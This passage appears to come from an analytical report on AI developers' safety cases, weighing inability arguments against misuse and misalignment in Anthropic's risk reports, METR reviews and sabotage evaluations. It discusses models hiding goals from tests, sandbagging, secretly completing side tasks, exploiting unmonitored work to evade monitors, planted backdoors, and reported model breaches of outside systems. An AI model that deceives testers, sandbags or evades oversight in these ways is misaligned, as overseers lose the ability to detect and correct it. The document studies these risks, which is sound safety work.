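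This is a useful way to think about some of the errors above. A developer who pictures a coalition will ask whether any member can do the tenth step or hide the operation, and won't be reassured just because the model can't do either alone. Ngo's emphasis on the setting also fits inability arguments, which depend on what the model can reach.

But his technical examples are mostly about defences. Two threats can require the same monitoring software but different evidence that a model is too weak to need it. In an inability argument, the developer has to say what would happen without the defences, and that depends on whether a person or the model itself is directing the model's actions.

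If a human leads the coalition, the developer can estimate the model's contribution by subtracting what the group could have done without it. If the AI leads, the coalition may not exist without it, which leaves nothing to subtract. An AI leader may also have done badly in the tests on purpose, and it may already have access that a human outsider would have to break in to get.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) gives another reason to keep the categories apart. It suggests that making an AI system less agentic lowers the risk from misalignment but raises the risk from misuse, because a more agentic system might resist people who tried to use it for harm. A developer who measured only the danger from the coalition as a whole could miss this trade-off. Such resistance wouldn't support a misuse inability argument, though, because a system that resists an instruction may still be able to carry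 it out.

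## What developers argue when a model is no longer too weak

The misuse inability argument can fail for one threat and still hold for another. If a model can help people make known chemical weapons but not new ones, the developer can add safeguards against help with known weapons and still argue that the model can't help with new ones. The misalignment argument is harder to divide, because a model that can plan and deceive can use those skills in almost any scheme. Anthropic has narrowed its argument to the claim that its models couldn't hide bad goals from the company's tests. The rest of its case depends on evidence about the models' goals and on monitoring.

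### Misuse: the inability claims that still stand

Anthropic splits chemical and biological misuse into two threats. In one, individuals or small groups with limited resources make a known type of weapon. In the other, better-resourced groups, perhaps with expert help, make a new type that could do far more damage than COVID-19. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (a report on the new model and its safety tests), Anthropic treats the model as having reached the threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons, so it still argues from inability only for novel weapons.

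OpenAI can rely less on this argument for hacking, because in September 2026 it placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical, the highest level for cyber risk in its safety policy. This also affects the misalignment argument, because OpenAI can no longer cite the failure of skilled hackers and needs separate evidence about what the model can do by itself.

A developer that can no longer argue that its model is too weak to be misused must rely on safeguards against misuse by users. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic lists the safeguards it used for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. Classifiers screened conversations in real time, outsiders could earn bounties for finding ways past them, and staff vetted any user who asked for an exemption. Anthropic also had controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4 had lighter protections, including training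 against harmful answers and a way for people to report vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's inability argument gave less reassurance than its safeguards did. Anthropic relied on safeguards against known weapons and rated that risk "very low but not negligible". For novel weapons, it relied on the model's weakness and rated the risk low "but with substantial uncertainty". One reason for the difference is that a novel weapon could kill far more people, and Anthropic calls novel weapons an inherently uncertain threat model. Developers can attack their own classifiers and measure how often they fail, but nobody has a list of the steps an unknown weapon would require.

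Anthropic has since changed the threshold for novel weapons in its August report, which the Russian technology site iXBT describes in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). The threshold used to cover models that significantly help attackers, but now covers only those that functionally replace scarce human expertise. A model that saved a team of experts a year of work without replacing any of them might have met the old definition but not the new one. A later finding that a model is below the threshold may therefore be due partly to the new wording and partly to the model's limits.

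For each threat, Anthropic says it estimates both how much risk its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The second estimate guards against a situation in which each developer truthfully claims to add little risk while the total keeps growing.

Safeguards can also fail in ways that a model's weakness can't. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were not working on the platforms it used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 contractors had 133 million conversations there. According to iXBT, a setting meant only for Anthropic's staff had switched off the blocking and the logging, and the February report did not cover these platforms as a source of risk.

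The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic then had a model search the conversations, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Still, Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors. The missing filters wouldn't have mattered if the models had been too weak to help such a person.

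### Why weakness alone stopped being enough against misalignment

Anthropic began to write about misalignment in this way before its policy required it to. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain that the policy had so far applied mainly to human misuse, and that they wrote the pilot as practice for later obligations. They concluded that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that misaligned actions by the models Anthropic had deployed as of summer 2025 would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

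In the pilot, Anthropic was strongly reassured by Claude Opus 4's limits when a harm would require long, reliable, undetected work, but less so when a single action might be enough. Critics of DeepMind's stealth requirement found the same weakness in it.

In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) describes his team's analysis of nine representative routes to catastrophe and concludes that current models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. A developer can't then argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous in any setting, although it might still argue that the model would fail to cause a catastrophe under particular conditions.

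Bowman also found the usual division of safety cases into capability, alignment and control inadequate for today's models. Each could fall short by itself, because the model is too capable for a pure inability argument, no test can yet prove that its goals are good, and monitoring has gaps. A developer can combine the three, but then has to check whether they depend on one another. For example, if the evidence that a model has good goals comes from tests that a deceptive model could pass, the alignment argument needs an inability argument to support it.

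Anthropic says that by February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had also saturated most of its automated tests of autonomy, meaning that the model scored too well for them to rule out the ability in question. The company based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought that better software and tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

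The survey has some value because the respondents had worked with the model. They said it struggled to manage an ambiguous week-long task by itself and to understand the organisation's priorities. But their estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, so they had either very different jobs or very different ways of judging. None of the 16 thought the model could replace a researcher, but even if they had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with as many as about 17% of all staff thinking it could. A larger survey would narrow that range, but it would still measure staff opinion rather than the model's abilities.

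On one of the remaining tests, the model exceeded Anthropic's threshold of a 300-fold speedup, which Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work. Using a new scaffold, the model made a piece of software run 427 times as fast, more than double the speedup it had achieved in Anthropic's standard set-up. Anthropic took this as a sign that current tools were holding the model back to some extent. It said that the model was in a "gray zone" and that the case for ruling out the higher level of autonomy was more tenuous than for any previous model.

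METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers the part of the February report on automating research. METR found that Anthropic was relying on the staff survey now that the tests were saturated, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The review drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

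According to the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had already committed to writing such a report for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It would then not have to rely on "difficult and subjective assessments" of capability to comply with its policy. In effect, the company agreed to argue as if its models might have reached the dangerous level. This is a sensible response to uncertainty, but the argument then depends on evidence about the models' goals, which is also hard to assess.

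### From "cannot cause harm" to "cannot hide bad goals"

Anthropic's February report makes four claims about Claude Opus 4.6:

1. A model trained by the company's current methods is relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of its own.
2. Tests of the model's alignment found no evidence of such goals.
3. The model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from those tests.
4. The model's limited ability to reason without visible text and to carry out long, complex plans makes ambitious harm very difficult while safeguards are in place.

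The first two claims are about the model's goals, so they don't belong in a pure inability argument, which has to assume that those goals are bad. The third and fourth claims are about inability, but they are narrower than a claim that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe. For the third, Anthropic needs to show only that the model couldn't fool its testers, and for the fourth it assumes that monitoring and security are working.

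The third claim matters because a clean test result means little if the model could have faked it. Suppose that before the tests there is a 5% chance that a model has dangerous goals. The tests always clear a model with good goals. They catch a model with dangerous goals 95% of the time if it can't hide them, and never if it can. If it certainly can't hide them, a clean result lowers the chance of dangerous goals to about 0.3%. If there is a 10% chance that it could hide them, the result is about 0.8%, and at 50% it is 2.7%. (All these figures are invented.)

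Some of the evidence for the third claim is indirect. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally got dates wrong, ignored tools it had and deleted files by accident, even in coding, where Anthropic had trained it heavily. A model that makes such mistakes would probably also slip up while concealing a goal across many monitored conversations. This argument is reasonable for a goal that affects everything the model does, but weaker for one it acts on once a year, since it would have few chances to make a mistake.

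Anthropic also used a test called SHADE-Arena, in which a model has to complete a hidden side task while appearing to work only on its main task. The model succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its written reasoning, and 16% of the time when the model couldn't reason in writing. Anthropic inferred that a model with similar skill and a real hidden goal would be overwhelmingly likely to get caught.

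That inference depends on how many hidden actions the plan requires. A plan that takes five in a row, each with an independent 18% chance of success, works about once in 5,300 attempts. But if one hidden action is enough and the model gets ten independent opportunities at the same rate, it succeeds at least once about 86% of the time. Staff would probably notice some of the failures, but perhaps only after the harm. Anthropic also didn't fine-tune the model for the test, so 18% may understate its ability. Anthropic ran a second test, of whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testers would never see it, but didn't trust the results because the test had not brought out the model's best performance.

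Anthropic had stronger evidence on hidden reasoning. In one test, it replaced the model's written reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. If the model had been storing secret steps in its exact choice of words, it should have done worse. The model did slightly better on some problems when it could produce meaningless filler before answering, such as "1 2 3", so it can do some work that nobody can read. Anthropic argues that this work can't involve many steps that build on one another, which a complex plan for sabotage would need, though it is less clear that simple sabotage would need them.

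Anthropic checked whether its tests would catch a misaligned model by trying them on models it had deliberately made to misbehave. An automated auditor identified the problem in seven out of ten models with planted quirks. One of the three it missed deliberately did poor research in a way that looked like ordinary weakness. In another exercise, a person working with an auditing agent identified all three sabotaging models without flagging either of the two harmless ones, but the sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they were doing. Researchers had worked hard to make the model difficult to catch in only one of the major exercises, which used a version of the much weaker Claude Haiku 3.5. These results are decent evidence against crude misbehaviour by a stronger model, but only weak evidence against careful deception.

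The third claim also depends on the first. Anthropic concedes that sandbagging is harder to rule out on tests of sabotage than on tests of mathematics or programming, where it trained the model to do well. But it thinks sandbagging is unlikely, because a model trained by its methods is unlikely to have dangerous goals. This reasoning is partly circular, because Anthropic trusts its tests of the model's goals on the grounds that the model can't deceive testers, and it believes this partly because the model probably has no goal that would lead it to deceive. The first claim does have other support, from earlier models and how Anthropic trained them. But if those models also hid something, the error could carry over to the assessment of the next one.

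In its review of the *Sabotage Risk Report*, METR mainly disagreed with the second claim. It questioned how sensitive the alignment tests were, because the model might have behaved better when it recognised a test. METR also noted some minor misaligned behaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there might be more. This makes the third claim less useful too, because tests that miss behaviour in plain view won't reveal a model's goals, even if the model can't hide anything.

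The fourth claim supports the safeguards. Anthropic argues that causing a catastrophe through a few dramatic acts would require a series of subtle and difficult steps, and that the model would probably get caught before completing them. Anthropic says this argument doesn't directly address small misaligned actions spread over a lot of work, such as doing slightly worse safety research every day. For those, it relies mainly on the first three claims, so the only inability argument left is that the model can't fool its testers.

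### The August report and its claim about covert capabilities

In April 2026 Anthropic assessed its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which examines the model's ability to reason without visible text, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively. Anthropic judged the overall risk very low but higher than for previous models, and said it would need to speed up its work on safeguards to keep the risk low. Anthropic (2026) still rated the risk very low in its June system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, but raised the rating to low in August. In a September system card, Anthropic attributes the August rating to increased uncertainty after that summer's incidents in cybersecurity tests.

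The August report begins by claiming that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it uses to assess and restrain its models. That includes evading the monitors that watch a model at work, as well as fooling an alignment test. The wording is more cautious than in February, when Anthropic called it *very* unlikely that Claude Opus 4.6 could hide its goals. The new claim would still hold if a model had some covert ability, as long as it wasn't strong.

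Anthropic then treats three kinds of misalignment separately. One is already known from the models' behaviour. The other two are unknown and severe. In one of these, the model has bad goals in almost all situations, and in the other, it has them only in certain situations.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim before safeguards | Its claim about safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | They are likely to prevent a catastrophe |
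| Unknown and severe, in certain situations | Expected harm is low | They are likely to prevent a catastrophe |
| Unknown and severe, almost everywhere | The model is very unlikely to have it | They are only somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe |

In the last row, Anthropic relies mostly on evidence that the model doesn't have such goals, because it is less confident that it could stop a model that did. That evidence includes the absence of warning signs in earlier models and in the company's tests, which is reassuring only if a misaligned model would have shown some. If the claim about covert capabilities is wrong, the argument in the last row becomes much weaker, and Anthropic's monitoring is least likely to help in that case.

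The middle row still includes an older kind of inability argument. Anthropic argues that a model would have to get so many things right to cause a catastrophe that current models would probably fail somewhere. This is now one of several reasons it gives, and it supports a claim about expected harm rather than a claim that the model couldn't cause any.

For most reversible harms inside the company, Anthropic's argument about safeguards is that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of them would happen where monitors are watching, the monitors would detect at least one, and staff would respond in time. Monitoring can therefore be useful against a model that keeps trying, even if it misses most attempts. Suppose, as an invented example, that monitors cover 80% of the model's work and catch 30% of the attempts they cover. If the attempts are independent, the monitors have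 a 24% chance of catching any one attempt but a 94% chance of catching at least one out of ten.

The calculation assumes that the model doesn't know which fifth of its work nobody monitors. If it does know and acts only there, the chance of catching it is zero however many attempts it makes. So the argument about monitoring also depends on the model being unable to identify the unmonitored work. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic acknowledges its models may understand their oversight better than researchers believe, which would reduce confidence that they can't exploit the gaps. Anthropic also says that covert capabilities may be stronger than it thinks, or might change suddenly as models grow.

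In an October 2026 filing with the US financial regulator, Anthropic says its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth breach of an outside system, which happened in January. The company's first search missed the breach, and it found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The investigation found no evidence that the models in these incidents had tried to evade oversight, so a breach by a model that can't hide its actions may still go unnoticed for months.

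Jurkovic and colleagues at METR published a review of the misalignment part of the August report in October 2026. They call it relatively lightweight, and METR expects different terms for future work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up their verdict as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low. The reviewers had only Anthropic's own report, so they could check whether its conclusions followed from its evidence, but not whether the evidence was complete. Completeness matters a great deal when the claim is that a model can't hide, because a few unmonitored places or overlooked transcripts could change the conclusion.

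In its November review of the section on automated research, METR questioned whether the models were still below the early-warning threshold. It had much better access for this review. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. The two reviews covered different questions, so we can't tell whether the same access would have led METR to similar doubts about misalignment.

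Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to review the report. According to iXBT, the review described the report as mostly candid but criticized it for being more reassuring in one section than the full record allowed and for leaving out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. A misaligned model would have a reason to approve of a reassuring report, so the praise is very weak evidence that the report is candid. The criticisms are more useful because people can check them against the documents.

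### Misalignment that someone builds in on purpose

The claims about naturally arising goals do not cover a model that someone has deliberately tampered with. In February, Anthropic said it could not definitively rule out that someone might sabotage training, for instance by poisoning the data. It added that narrow hidden behaviours planted this way would be especially hard to catch. In August, Anthropic addressed this problem in a separate claim, that "risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low".

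The company offers two reasons. First, it would be difficult to build a harmful behaviour into a model through the current training process, keep it effective and evade detection. Second, few people would want to do so, because someone acting in their own interest gains little from a catastrophe.

Both reasons concern a human attacker rather than the model's abilities. Anthropic argues that the attacker lacks the means and the motive. A developer might argue much the same in a misuse case, except that there the attacker would be asking the finished model for help instead of tampering with its training. The claim about covert capabilities doesn't help much here either, because a tampered model, like the coding models with the 2024 trigger, doesn't have to outwit anyone.

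The argument about motive seems the weaker of the two. Someone who doesn't want a catastrophe might still want a model that secretly favours them, for instance by giving them access to its users' systems, and that could lead to a catastrophe they didn't intend. A government might also have reasons to sabotage a foreign company's models.

The argument about difficulty would be more convincing with evidence about who can influence training and how quickly the company would notice tampering. Anthropic's admission about its vendors is relevant because contractors on the feedback platforms supply material that can shape a model's behaviour, though one contractor among 50,000 might have little influence. The failure of the biological filters shows that an important control was off for eleven months without the company noticing, although it doesn't show that anyone could have planted a hidden goal.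 Anthropic's August report has about nine pages on covert capabilities and no more than one on deliberate tampering.
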